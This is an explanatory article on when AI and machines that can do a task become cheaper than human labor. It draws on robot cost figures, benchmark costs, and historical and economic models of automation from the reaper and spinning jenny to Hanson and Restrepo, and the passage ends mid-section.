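# Cost-per-task thresholds: when AI that can do a job becomes worth deploying

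## What it means for AI to be able to do a task but cost too much

An AI system can be capable of a task and still go unused because a person does it for less. The deployment threshold is the point at which the AI's full cost for a task falls to the human cost. This threshold matters for forecasts of automation because employers also consider cost, so years can pass between the first demonstration that a machine can do a task and an employer's decision to use it.

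Digit, a humanoid robot from the American company Agility Robotics, is a current example. It moves plastic bins between conveyor belts and storage racks in warehouses. Agility plans to list on the stock market and so had to disclose its finances. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports that Agility intends to charge about $8,500 a month for the next version, Digit v5, plus a one-off deployment fee of $25,000. Rojas (2026), in *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor*, spreads that fee over the robot's five-year life, for a total of about $107,000 a year. For a warehouse that runs a single 40-hour shift a week, that is about $51 an hour, compared with the $30.50 an hour, including benefits, that Agility uses as the cost of a human worker.

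Even this comparison favors the robot, because it assumes that Digit gets as much done in an hour as a person does. Agility hasn't published how many totes Digit moves in an hour. *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?* (Minevich, 2026), a commentary written with Navin Chaddha, cites an estimate by the bank JPMorgan that it currently takes about two humanoids to match one worker. If Digit is typical, using robots to match an hour of one worker's output costs about $103, more than three times the human cost.

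Running a leased Digit for longer hours makes it much cheaper per hour. On two ten-hour shifts, six days a week, it costs about $17 an hour, and Rojas puts the break-even near 68 hours a week. Minevich's figures from the same filing, $40 an hour on one shift and $20 on two, differ because they are for a customer who buys the robot outright. But if it takes two Digits to match one worker's output, the break-even for a lease doubles to about 135 of the 168 hours in a week, which leaves less than five hours a day for charging and repairs.

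In nearly three years, Digit robots have logged a little over 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, about as many as 31 full-time workers log in one year. Price may not be the main reason for the low total, since the product is young. Still, a warehouse with one shift would lose money on a Digit at these terms, however well the robot carries totes.

### Capability and deployment

Capability is what a system can do, whatever it costs. Deployment is regular use for real work, beyond trials and demonstrations. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, an assessment of robots by a research group that tracks AI progress, rates each task on a five-step scale. The scale runs from early research, through laboratory validation and pilot projects, to production, which is the only step that requires proven economic value.

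Towel folding shows how long a task can remain at the stages before AI is worth deploying. In 2010, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, had a robot pick towels it had never seen from a heap and fold them, and it succeeded in all 50 trials (Ness, 2010, *Researchers develop a robot that folds towels*). This was a real advance in capability because cloth's unpredictable shape makes it hard for robots to handle.

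The robot was also extremely slow. Pieter Abbeel, one of the team's leaders, said in the University of California's *The physics of folding clothes* (2011) that the program took maybe five minutes to find one corner of the towel because it compared pairs of camera images pixel by pixel from many viewpoints. It then started again for the second corner. A towel took 20 minutes at first and a minute and a half after more work, according to WGBH's *Robots are really bad at folding towels* (2015).

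*Robot identifies and folds clothes* (Eavesdropper, 2011) gives the price of the robot, a Willow Garage PR2, as $400,000. If it worked 10,000 hours before wearing out, the hardware alone would cost $40 an hour, or about $13 a towel at the first speed and $1 at the second. Someone who earns $20 an hour and folds two towels a minute costs about 17 cents a towel. Even after the thirteenfold speed-up, then, the robot would cost about six times as much per towel as the person. The working life, the wage and the human pace are guesses, but the robot would still be more expensive if they were quite far off.

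Towel folding has since moved much closer to real use. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a robot from the French startup Gobano Robotics that worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a 99.5 percent success rate, by the company's count. Its throughput was 68 percent of a human worker's. A laundry can accept that if an hour of the robot costs less than 68 percent of what an hour of the worker costs.

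### The terms of the comparison

A task here is a piece of work whose result someone can accept or reject, such as a folded towel or a repaired bug. The human cost is the full cost of having a person do the task to the required standard, which is higher than the wage because it includes overheads.

A machine has both fixed and running costs. A fixed cost, such as buying a robot or fitting software into a company's systems, stays the same however much work the machine does. A running cost grows with each hour or task. People who mix the two can disagree widely about what the same machine costs. Minevich points out that the consultancy Roland Berger's much-repeated figure of $2 an hour for a humanoid robot covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance, but omits the purchase or lease. The figure is a good estimate of the running cost but not a usable price for the robot's labor.

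For software, the main running cost is usually inference, the computing a trained model uses each time it works. Providers mostly charge for inference by the token, a chunk of text about the size of a short word. Tokens are easy to count but a poor measure of what a task costs. *The Price of AI Is Not the Cost of AI* (Bellio, 2026), an article from IBM, which sells such systems, gives the example of a developer who asks a coding assistant to fix one bug. The assistant scans the code, reads documentation, writes a patch, runs a test, fails it, fetches more material and tries again. The developer pays for every step. A model with cheaper tokens can easily make the fix more expensive if it needs more rounds of correction.

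Total spending is also a poor guide. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip maker Nvidia, said in Axios' *AI can cost more than human workers now* (2026) that computing costs his team far more than its employees do. That doesn't show that AI costs more than a person for any particular task. A team can run up a huge computing bill because each task is expensive, or because each task is so cheap that the team does a thousand times as many. Telling these cases apart requires the cost per successful task, which is all spending on attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of acceptable results.

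Evidence about capability mostly comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) tested 24 models on 690 office tasks. The best system of 2024 had completed 43 percent of them, and the best of 2026, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7 percent. The study also recorded cost, which many benchmarks leave out, and found that a cheap 2026 model, Qwen3.5, beat the best 2024 system at about a hundredth of the cost. The study's cost per task is total spending divided by all 690 tasks, including failures, so the cost per successful task is somewhat higher, and for the 2024 system more than double.

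Another common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person four hours. The measure doesn't include cost, so two models can have the same horizon even if one needs fifty times as much computing.

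### The threshold as an inequality

In words, a system reaches its deployment threshold when an acceptable result from it costs no more, everything counted, than an acceptable result from a person:

*AI cost per acceptable result ≤ human cost per acceptable result*

The left side has a fixed and a running part, so it is often more useful to write it out:

*(fixed cost ÷ number of results) + running cost per result ≤ human cost per result*

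At a hypothetical company, a clerk who costs $40 an hour takes half an hour to answer a complicated complaint, so the human cost is $20. An AI system can answer one for $12 in running costs, including failed attempts and checking, but fitting it into the company's systems costs $50,000. If the company expects 5,000 complaints over the system's life, the fixed cost adds $10 to each, bringing the AI's cost to $22. The cost ratio, the AI's cost divided by the human cost, is then 1.1, so the clerk keeps the work. At 10,000 complaints, the fixed cost per complaint falls to $5, the AI's total cost to $17 and the ratio to 0.85. The human and AI costs are equal at 6,250 complaints.

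The system's capability is the same throughout this example. It crossed the threshold because it handled more complaints, but other changes could have had the same effect. If the running cost fell from $12 to $9, the AI would cost $19 per complaint and be cheaper than the clerk even at 5,000 complaints. If the clerk's time rose to $50 an hour, the human cost would be $25, and the AI would be cheaper at its original $22. So a system can cross the threshold in one company or country years before it does in another.

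The inequality doesn't account for buyers who will sometimes pay more than the human cost to get work done faster or at hours when nobody wants to do it. But few companies will reorganize a department to save two percent, so the ratio of AI cost to human cost probably has to fall some way below 1 before many of them deploy AI.

### An old comparison

Governments were making this comparison sixty years ago. ALPAC (1966), the report of a US expert committee on automatic language processing, examined machine translation from Russian, which the Air Force had been running at about 100,000 words a day since February 1964. An appendix, the National Academies' *Machine Translation at the Foreign Technology Division, U.S. Air Force Systems Command*, gives the cost as about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, excluding overheads and equipment. Computing was not the main expense; entering the text accounted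 for 11 percent of the total, and people correcting the output accounted for 31 percent.

The machine compared well with the Air Force's own translators, who cost about $40 on a similar basis, but badly with the rest of the market. Outside contractors charged about $33 with overheads included, and another government service, the Joint Publications Research Service, could do the same volume faster for less than half the price. That service had 4,000 translators under contract and used only about 300 of them in an average month, so a shortage of translators did not justify using the machine. The machine translations were also worse, even after correction. In one test on physics texts, their readers were 11 percent slower and understood 13 percent less than readers of human translations. ALPAC concluded that the government should choose between people and machines by "cost for a particular result",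 which is roughly the inequality above.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the same reasoning to human-level AI as a whole. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, wrote that machines with human-like performance "will make economic sense only when they cost less than ...". Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take about 100 million MIPS, where one MIPS is a million computer instructions a second. The largest supercomputers of the day reached a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec expected their successors to have more than enough power within a decade, but thought it unlikely that anyone would use them to imitate a person, because people were plentiful and cheap and the supercomputers were needed for physics work that nothing else could do.

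Moravec therefore predicted that powerful enough hardware would exist by about 2008 but would not be affordable until the 2020s. The second date depends on what counts as affordable, which Moravec set at about $1,000 for a machine "brain". Grace (2015), writing for the forecasting project AI Impacts, pointed out that a $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, hundreds of times less than the value of its work. Grace put the break-even price at around $1 million for a machine that lasts three years and replaces someone paid $50 an hour. That figure assumes the machine works most of the day and night (at 40 hours a week it would be nearer $300,000), but either way Moravec's price was far too low. By Grace's reckoning, correcting it makes the affordable date a bit more than a decade earlier. Moravec had the principle right, but compared the machine's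 purchase price with a person's cost without first converting both to a cost per hour.

Grace also calculated that hardware of the size Moravec had in mind already cost about $3 an hour in 2015. Human-level AI had not appeared, because cheap computing is no help without software that can do the work.

### Reasons other than cost

Many AI systems go unused even though they are cheap. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared people and AI agents on the same computer-based tasks. The people charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the agents used $0.94 or $2.39 of computing, depending on the model. Those figures put the cost ratio below 0.1, well past the threshold for deployment. But the agents' averages cover all tasks, including those they did badly, and leave out the cost of any human checking. The paper describes the savings as conditional on agents reaching the desired quality.

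Unreliability is thus one common reason AI goes unused. Epoch AI considers unreliability and poor transfer to new objects and places a bigger obstacle for robots than speed, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. This is only partly convincing, since working 20 hours instead of eight makes up for a factor of 2.5, and Epoch AI puts typical robots at three to ten times slower than people. An hour of robot work therefore still has to cost less than an hour of human work. Integration is another reason. Minevich notes that a robot that needs an engineer whenever its surroundings change is really a permanent engineering project. The law can also keep robotaxis off a city's streets however cheap the ride, and people often stick to the way they have always worked.

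Some of these obstacles become costs when somebody pays to deal with them. The checker's wage and the engineer's fee both belong on the left side of the inequality. Legal restrictions and people's habits mostly have no such price. Isolating cost means asking whether a system would be worth using if it were legal and its users were willing, which is a narrower question than whether anyone will use it.

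### The order of the judgment

The cost of human labor comes first because every other cost is compared with it. A robot arm that costs more than a low-wage worker may cost less than a high-wage one. Next comes the running cost of each successful result. For software, this means reading benchmark scores alongside computing costs, since some of the most impressive results from reasoning models were very expensive, and checking whether the comparison gets worse as tasks get longer. Review, errors and rework add to this cost. Fixed costs, which for physical systems such as robotaxis include the vehicle and its sensors, then have to be spread over a realistic amount of work.

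If the total is still above the human cost, an estimate of how fast it will fall gives a forecast date for the threshold. This date usually differs from the date of the first demonstration, so anyone who says a capability "arrived" in a certain year has to choose between the two. The choice also affects estimates of takeoff, the period of disputed length in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. If AI researchers, when first demonstrated, still cost more than the people they would replace, a forecaster who counts them from that date will have them start work too early.

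## The economic rule for replacing workers with machines

Economists had a rule for replacing workers with machines long before AI could do the work. A firm automates a task when the machine costs less per unit of output than the worker. This comparison is simple for one firm at one moment. Most of the theory is about harder cases, where firms differ in size, wages differ between countries, or automation itself changes wages.

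### The reaper and the size of the farm

In 1966, the economist Paul David used a version of the rule to explain why American farmers took so long to buy mechanical reapers, horse-drawn machines that cut grain. *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016) reports that Obed Hussey patented a reaper in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick in 1834, but farmers didn't buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s. McCormick sold two in 1840, and the McCormick brothers made and sold more than 5,000 in 1859.

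David's explanation was that most farms were too small. A reaper's yearly cost is fixed, while the saving in wages grows with every acre. The farm size at which the two are equal is:

*threshold acreage = yearly cost of the reaper ÷ (daily wage × days of labor saved per acre)*

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reaper costs $24 a year in interest and wear and saves 0.4 days of labor per acre. At a wage of $1.25 a day, it saves 50 cents an acre, so the threshold is 48 acres. If the wage rises to $1.60, it saves 64 cents an acre and the threshold drops to 37.5 acres. A farmer with 40 acres of grain, who was right not to buy the reaper at the old wage, now has a reason to buy it.

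David thought something like this happened in the Midwest, where railroad building raised the price of labor. *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, a student paper, summarizes the estimates. At the start of the 1850s, a farmer needed about 46 acres of wheat to justify a reaper, 21 acres more than the average farm grew. By the middle of the decade, the gap had narrowed to five acres.

The average farm size doesn't show how many farms were above the threshold. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, improved the test by comparing the threshold with the full distribution of farm sizes in Ontario to predict the number of reapers, which could be checked against the actual number. The predictions followed the actual path of adoption. This approach also helps explain why adoption so often starts slowly and then surges. When many farms are just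 below the threshold, a small change in wages or machine prices makes the machine worth buying for many of them at once.

Pomfret also found that in Ontario, improvements to the reaper mattered most, followed by the scale of farming, with wages and machine prices last. David, by contrast, had given most weight to the price of labor relative to the price of machines. Alan Olmstead, another economic historian, similarly criticized David's American study for assuming that the reaper hardly changed between 1833 and the 1870s. Some farmers complained that Hussey's early machines clogged in damp grain and left the stubble too long, and McCormick later admitted that the two reapers sold in 1840 were not very useful. So part of the twenty-year delay came from waiting for a reaper that worked properly.

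### Why high-wage countries automate first

Joseph Zeira used the same rule to explain why some countries mechanize and others don't. In the model of Zeira (1998), *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, new technologies save labor but require more capital, and only countries with high productivity adopt them. A later paper, Nakamura and Zeira (2018), *Automation and Unemployment*, has a compact form of the condition. Producers use a machine for task *j* only if

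*R × k(j) ≤ w*

Here *k(j)* is the price of a machine that does the task, *w* is the wage for the same amount of work, and *R* is one plus the interest rate, because machines in the model last for a single period. If a machine costs $20,000, lasts a year and does one person's job, its total cost at 5 percent interest is $21,000. Firms buy it in a country where the worker costs $40,000 but not in one where the worker costs $10,000, even if engineers in both countries know how to build it.

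Automation then raises wages, because workers in the remaining tasks have more capital to work with and so are more productive. Higher wages make the next machine worth buying. The high-wage country pulls further ahead, while the low-wage country may never start automating. Zeira therefore concludes that adopting technology amplifies productivity differences between countries.

### Two limits on automation

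David and Zeira mostly assumed that the machine could do the job. *The Race between Man and Machine*, a 2018 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, presents a model that separates whether a machine can do a job from whether using it saves money.

The model orders all the tasks in the economy by how good people are at them relative to machines, with people's advantage increasing from left to right. If an hour of labor costs *W* and a person produces *γ(i)* units of task *i* in that hour, a unit made by a person costs *W ÷ γ(i)*. A unit made by a machine costs *R*, the price of renting enough machinery to produce one unit.

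Moving right along the line, people get more productive, so the human cost per unit falls. At some point it drops below *R*. Call the last task before that point the cost limit, because up to there a machine is cheaper and beyond it a person is. There is also a feasibility limit, the last task that any existing machine can do. A firm needs a machine that is both possible and cheaper, so automation stops at whichever limit comes first:

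*tasks automated = the smaller of (feasibility limit, cost limit)*

For example, suppose a warehouse has five tasks and its workers cost $30 an hour. A person is as fast as a robot at moving bins, twice as fast at stacking boxes and three times as fast at picking mixed items. Robots can't yet pack fragile goods or inspect returns, but if they could, a person would be five times as fast at packing and ten times as fast at inspecting. Paying a person to do the work a robot would do in an hour therefore costs $30 for bins, $15 for boxes, $10 for picking, $6 for packing and $3 for inspecting.

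| Robot's full cost per hour | Tasks where the robot would be cheaper | Tasks the robot can do | Tasks automated | What stops the next task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Cost |
| $20 | 1 | 3 | 1 | Cost |
| $12 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Cost |
| $8 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Cost and feasibility |
| $5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Feasibility |
| $2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | Feasibility |

Now suppose a laboratory shows that a robot can pack fragile goods. If robots cost $12 an hour, the warehouse will wait years before using them for packing, because they are too expensive even for picking, which they can already do. If they cost $5 an hour, it will start using them for packing as soon as it can get them.

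Wages also matter in only one of these cases. At a robot price of $12, a rise in wages from $30 to $40 lifts the human cost of picking from $10 to $13.33, and the warehouse hands picking over to the robots. At a robot price of $5, wages could double to $60 and the warehouse would still automate three tasks. It would gladly replace its packers, but nobody can sell it a robot that packs. Wages enter the comparison of costs and have no direct effect on what a machine is able to do. (In the long run they have an indirect one, since expensive labor gives inventors a reason to work on replacing it. Acemoglu and Restrepo include this in a fuller version of their model.)

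The "smaller of two limits" rule works only if tasks can be ordered so that machines become able to do them in the same order in which they become cheap to automate. Real technology does not always follow such an order, and a robot might manage the fourth task before the third. The underlying test still works one task at a time: whether a machine can do the task, and whether it costs less than a worker.

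### When automation changes the wage

The warehouse is too small to affect market wages, so it pays $30 however much it automates. Automating half the tasks in an economy will change wages, and therefore the labor cost that machines have to undercut.

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) ranks jobs by how much advantage people have over computers. Computers do the jobs below a border in this ranking, people do the jobs above it, and the border rises as computers get cheaper. Doing any one job better makes the others more valuable, so a computer competes with people for the job at the border but makes the work of people above it more valuable.

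At the border between jobs done by people and jobs done by computers, employers are indifferent between the two, so the yearly wage must equal the number of computers that do one person's work times the yearly cost of a computer. If a person in that job does the work of ten computers and a computer costs $4,000 a year, the wage is $40,000. If the cost of a computer then falls to $1,000 a year, the new wage depends on how far the border has moved. Pay rises with automation, to $50,000, if the border has moved to a job where a person does the work of 50 computers, but falls to $30,000 if it has moved only to a job where a person does the work of 30.

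Hanson thinks wages rise with the economy while computers do few jobs, because human labor is scarce and important. Once computers do most jobs, there may be no jobs left where the human advantage is big enough to make up for ever cheaper computers, and wages fall almost as fast as computer prices. The change could be quick. In one of Hanson's examples, the human advantage is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way along the line as in the job one quarter of the way along. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. The human advantage at the border triples while the cost of a computer falls to a quarter, so the wage drops by about 25 percent even as output per person more than doubles.

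In the model, this fall in wages doesn't happen if the human advantage keeps growing without limit toward the far end of the line, or if people will always pay for some services because a human provides them.

Hanson also includes the cost of buying now rather than waiting for prices to fall, which simpler versions of the rule leave out. Suppose a computer costs $100,000 and prices halve every two years. A buyer who waits a year pays about $71,000 for the same computer. With 5 percent interest and no wear, a computer bought today has to earn about $34,000 in its first year to be worth buying now, compared with $5,000 if prices were stable. Rapid progress therefore gives buyers a reason to wait.

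In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. Cost is then the only limit on replacing workers with machines. Restrepo finds that as computing power expands, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work, which is what that computing could have earned in its best other use.

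Suppose AI needs ten units of computing to do an hour of an accountant's work, and each unit could earn $2 elsewhere. No employer will pay an accountant much more than $20 an hour, because the computing costs $20. The wage also can't stay far below $20, because employers would then hire accountants and use the computing elsewhere, and competition for accountants would raise their pay.

Hanson and Restrepo both tie the wage to the cost of a machine. In Hanson's late phase, the wage keeps falling with computer prices. In Restrepo's long run, output is linear in computing and labor, so an extra unit of computing always adds the same amount of output. A wage tied to that amount should level off, at least once software stops reducing the computing needed for an hour of work. Labor's share of the economy still shrinks toward zero, because total output keeps growing faster than wages.

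As a result, some work may stay with people permanently, even though AI can do all work in Restrepo's model. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. The economy eventually automates all of the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to humans because the computing is worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that most human work won't be automated, which is a stronger claim than Restrepo's own, that much of today's work "may never be automated".

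These results concern a distant limit. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of the paper, praise it for defining AGI in economic terms and describe its predictions as being about a world with abundant computing. An employer can't use them to decide what to do in 2027, but they mean that forecasts of automation across a whole economy can't treat the human cost as fixed. As machines get cheaper, the wage they have to undercut can rise for decades, as in Zeira's model and Hanson's early phase, or fall along with machine costs.

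### Objections to the rule

One objection is that machines rarely make quite the same thing as people, so their costs per unit are not directly comparable. Acemoglu gives the example of supermarket self-checkout in Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*. It cuts the store's labor costs without making checkout more efficient, because the customer does the work.

Suppose a cashier costs the store 60 cents per basket and a self-checkout machine costs 20 cents, but the customer spends two extra minutes scanning, which at $15 an hour is worth 50 cents. The machine's total cost is 70 cents, more than the cashier's. The store will probably install it anyway, because the store saves 40 cents and the customer bears the 50-cent loss. So the rule still predicts what the store does if it counts only the costs the store pays. If enough customers go to a competitor, the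 lost sales count as part of the machine's cost. But the rule can't show that automation makes everyone better off, and in this example the customer is worse off. The rule also doesn't apply when a machine makes something that people couldn't make at any price, because there is no labor cost to compare with the machine's.

A second objection is that the models treat the list of tasks as fixed, although new kinds of work keep appearing. Hanson acknowledges that the 2001 model leaves them out. Nakamura and Zeira include them, and the rule still holds. In their model, new tasks spread workers over more kinds of work, so fewer people do each one, their labor is more valuable and wages rise. Higher wages make it easier for machines to cost less than workers in the old tasks. If new tasks appear too slowly, wages stay too low to justify the next machine and automation stops.

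New tasks do change the outlook for workers. Nakamura and Zeira find that unemployment caused by automation shrinks toward zero over time, partly because they assume that labor's share of output never falls to zero. They base this assumption on the fact that the share has historically stayed around two thirds. In Restrepo's model, labor's share goes to zero. The disagreement is about whether machines will be able to do the new tasks too. In the past they mostly couldn't, at least at first. An AI that can do all valuable work could do a new task as soon as someone thinks of it, so new tasks would protect wages only to the extent that computing is scarce.

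The best-supported objection is that firms reorganize work instead of replacing people with machines one task at a time. Nakamura and Zeira admit that their model treats a task and a job as the same thing, although a taxi driver also arranges trips and collects fares. Self-driving cars could eliminate drivers' jobs even though drivers can still do those other tasks. The company compares its whole current arrangement with a new one in which, say, an app takes the payment.

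Reapers are a well-documented case. David assumed that each farmer bought a reaper alone and used it on one farm. Olmstead checked McCormick's sales records from the 1850s and found that about a quarter of purchases were in the names of two owners, usually with different surnames. Other farmers hired a reaper, at 50 to 75 cents an acre in 1852. Olmstead and Rhode (1995) later found a surprisingly large number of small farmers among the early buyers in *Beyond the Threshold*, and credited local markets and cooperative exchanges with speeding up the reaper's spread.

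Sharing and hiring reapers weaken David's threshold of 46 acres per farm. Two neighbors with 25 acres each can meet it together by sharing a reaper. A farmer who hires one by the acre has no fixed cost to spread and only needs the fee to be lower than the wages the machine saves. Farmers still have to compare costs, so Olmstead corrected the threshold by basing the break-even on all the grain the machine would cut, on however many farms. The correction matters more in some places than in others. Pomfret found no evidence of sharing in Ontario, where the layout of farms may have made it hard to move reapers between neighbors, and the single-farm threshold worked well there.

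Reorganizing work can also make a machine worth buying. A farmer who owns a reaper has a reason to plant more wheat, and the larger crop then justifies the reaper's cost. Someone who looks only at last year's acreage would wrongly conclude that the reaper isn't worth buying. Firms can also give a machine only part of a task, which *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) finds is often the cheapest choice. A firm therefore has to compare the machine's cost, given how the firm would actually use it, with the cost of the cheapest way to organize the work without it.

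## Setting the human cost to beat: robot arms and low wages

The human cost of a task depends on which worker the machine would replace and which expenses the employer would stop paying. Two people who agree on a robot's price can still disagree about whether it is worth buying if one compares it with a local worker's hourly wage and the other with the full cost of a worker abroad.

### Which worker, and at what cost

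The human cost to beat is everything the employer would save by replacing the worker, including the wage. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an American sewing worker earns $16 an hour and sews four T-shirts in that time, so the wage comes to $4 a shirt. Payroll taxes, insurance, paid leave and training might bring the total to $22 an hour, or $5.50 a shirt. A machine that sews shirts for $5 each, everything included, would then be cheaper than the worker, though it costs more than the wage alone. Overheads count only if the employer would really save them, and a factory that replaces one worker out of forty still needs the supervisor and the building.

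The company could also buy its shirts from a factory abroad. If a worker there costs $2 an hour and sews at the same speed, labor costs 50 cents a shirt, and freight and import duty might add 60 cents. The human cost is then $1.10, and the machine's cost would have to fall by 78 percent to match it. A new tariff of $4 a shirt would raise the human cost to $5.10 and make the machine worth using. The local worker is still the right comparison for moving bins in an American warehouse, because nobody can do that job from another country.

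Workers also differ in speed. Someone who sews six shirts an hour for the same pay costs about $3.67 a shirt, so the $5 machine is cheaper than an average worker but more expensive than a fast one. A company replacing a whole sewing line should compare the machine with the average worker. If it can choose whom to replace, it will start with the slowest, and the machine will save less per shirt as it replaces faster workers. Speed matters much less under piece rates, because the company pays the same for each shirt no matter who sews it.

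Extra shifts lower a machine's hourly cost, as they do for Digit, but workers cost at least as much per hour on a night shift as on a day shift.

### Payback for a robot arm

Factories often judge a robot by its payback period, the time it takes for the yearly savings to add up to the initial spending:

*payback in years = (arm + integration) ÷ (workers replaced × yearly cost of a worker − yearly upkeep)*

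The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, valued the world's yearly robot installations at $16.7 billion in *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026). Xinhua's *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations* (2025) reports that factories installed 542,000 robots in 2024. If both figures cover the same year, the average robot cost about $31,000. Japanese makers charge less. The Japan Robot Association's *Manipulator and Robot Statistics* (2026) imply prices of about 2.8 million yen (roughly $18,000) for a welding robot and 2.0 million yen (roughly $13,000) for an assembly robot in July to September 2026, at 155 yen to the dollar.

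An arm can't do anything useful until somebody designs a gripper, builds a safety fence, sets up a way to bring parts to the arm in a fixed position, programs the movements and tests the whole cell. This integration work often costs more than the arm. The calculation assumes $69,000 for integration, a little over twice the price of the arm, for a total of $100,000. It also assumes the arm lasts ten years and does the work of one person on each shift of 2,000 hours a year. Upkeep, including power, is assumed to cost $8,000 a year for one shift and $2,000 more for each extra shift.

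The high wage is $30.50 an hour, including benefits, which is the figure Agility Robotics uses for an American warehouse worker. The low wage is $6 an hour, an illustrative figure for a middle-income country. The last column shows the hourly labor cost at which the robot breaks even over its life if the buyer must also earn 10 percent a year on the investment.

| Shifts | Payback at $30.50 an hour | Payback at $6 an hour | Break-even labor cost |
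|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.9 years | 25 years | $12.14 an hour |
| Two | 0.9 years | 7.1 years | $6.57 an hour |
| Three | 0.6 years | 4.2 years | $4.71 an hour |

On one shift, the low-wage factory saves $12,000 in labor but spends $8,000 on upkeep, so the robot wears out long before it pays for itself. On three shifts, the robot is a reasonable investment even at the low wage. For the high-wage factory, it is worth buying in every case.

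The arm's price affects the payback less than the integration cost does, and the amount of work the arm replaces matters more than either. At the low wage with three shifts, halving the arm's price shortens the payback from 4.2 years to 3.5, while halving the integration cost shortens it to 2.7. An arm that is a third slower than a person replaces only two workers over three shifts, which doubles the payback to 8.3 years. At the high wage, the slow arm still pays for itself in eleven months.

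So the wage, the hours and the speed determine the payback period, because they multiply one another. A higher wage shortens it most when the savings barely exceed the upkeep. On one shift, a rise from $6 to $12 an hour cuts the payback period from 25 years to about six.

Freeman (2020), a study of Chinese firms that imported robots between 2001 and 2012, estimated that one robot replaces about 15 workers on average, far more than the figure used here. If that were literally true, a $100,000 robot system would pay for itself in about two years even at a wage of $2 an hour, and it would be hard to explain why so few Chinese firms bought one. Firms that used robots also hired more people. The estimate comes from a statistical model of firms' output, not from a count of workers who left, and may partly reflect other improvements that firms made at the same time.

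### The spinning jenny

The economic historian Robert Allen did a similar calculation for the spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that let one person spin many threads at once. James Hargreaves developed it in Lancashire in the 1760s. Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, asked why spinners in Britain bought it and spinners in France and India didn't. Allen looked for the rate of return *r* that makes ten years of savings worth the price of the jenny, *J*:

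*J = sum over years t = 1 to 10 of (w × days saved − m) ÷ (1 + r)^t*

*days saved = Y × D × (1 − 1 ÷ P)*

Here *w* is a spinner's daily wage, *m* is yearly maintenance, *Y* is the number of working days in a year, *D* is the share of each day spent spinning and *P* is output per hour on the jenny relative to the spinning wheel. In Allen's most likely case, a spinner works 250 days a year, spends 40 percent of each day spinning and produces three times as much per hour on the jenny, which saves about 67 full days of work a year.

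Measuring costs and gains in days of wages shows why the countries differed. A jenny cost about 134 days' wages in England and 311 in France, and Allen put annual maintenance at a tenth of the price. After maintenance, an English spinner gained 53 days' wages a year and recovered the price in two and a half years. A French spinner gained 36 and needed almost nine years, by which time the jenny was nearly worn out. The returns were 38 percent in England, 2.5 percent in France and −5.2 percent in India, when other investments earned about 15 percent. The Indian figure is the least certain because Allen had to estimate the price of a jenny there.

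Adoption followed the same pattern. Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies by 1788, while France had about 900 in 1790, almost all in factories with state support. French spinners knew about the jenny but showed little interest in it. John Holker, a French government inspector, had sent his son to Lancashire for one in 1771, and the government promoted copies of it.

Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, dispute Allen's assumption that a spinner who bought a jenny would make the same amount of yarn as before in a third of the time. Under that assumption, the jenny would run for only about 33 days a year. If the spinner kept working 100 days and sold three times as much yarn, the returns on Allen's own data would be 139 percent in England and 53.5 percent in France, high enough to make the jenny worth buying in both countries.

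Allen stood by the assumption, arguing that spinners aimed for a certain standard of living and worked only enough to reach it. Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, find this implausible for people as poor as most spinners. A better defense is that someone had to buy the extra yarn. In a follow-up, *The Spinning Jenny and the Guillotine* (2011), Gragnolati and colleagues concluded that labor-saving machines were profitable only if sales grew enough after a producer adopted them.

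Humphries and Schneider also dispute the English wage. Allen bases his full-time figures on a "sturdy hardworking young spinner" who makes a pound of yarn a day. Their archival records, to which they added more than 1,500 observations, show that few spinners made that much and that spinners earned little even compared with other working women. If English spinners earned half of what Allen assumed, his formula gives a return of about 8 percent instead of 38, too low to justify buying a jenny.

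The jenny is therefore good evidence that the price of a machine relative to wages differed widely between countries, but weaker evidence that wages alone explain who bought one. Plausible changes to the assumed hours or wage can reverse the conclusion about whether a jenny was worth buying in France or England.

### When farm workers suddenly became scarce

A policy change gives a cleaner test because it affects some employers more than others at a known date. Until the end of 1964, an agreement with Mexico let US farms hire almost half a million seasonal workers, known as braceros, each year. The US government ended the program to raise American farm workers' pay. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states by the Mexican share of their seasonal farm labor in 1955. In the six most exposed states, braceros had made up about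 a third of the seasonal workforce.

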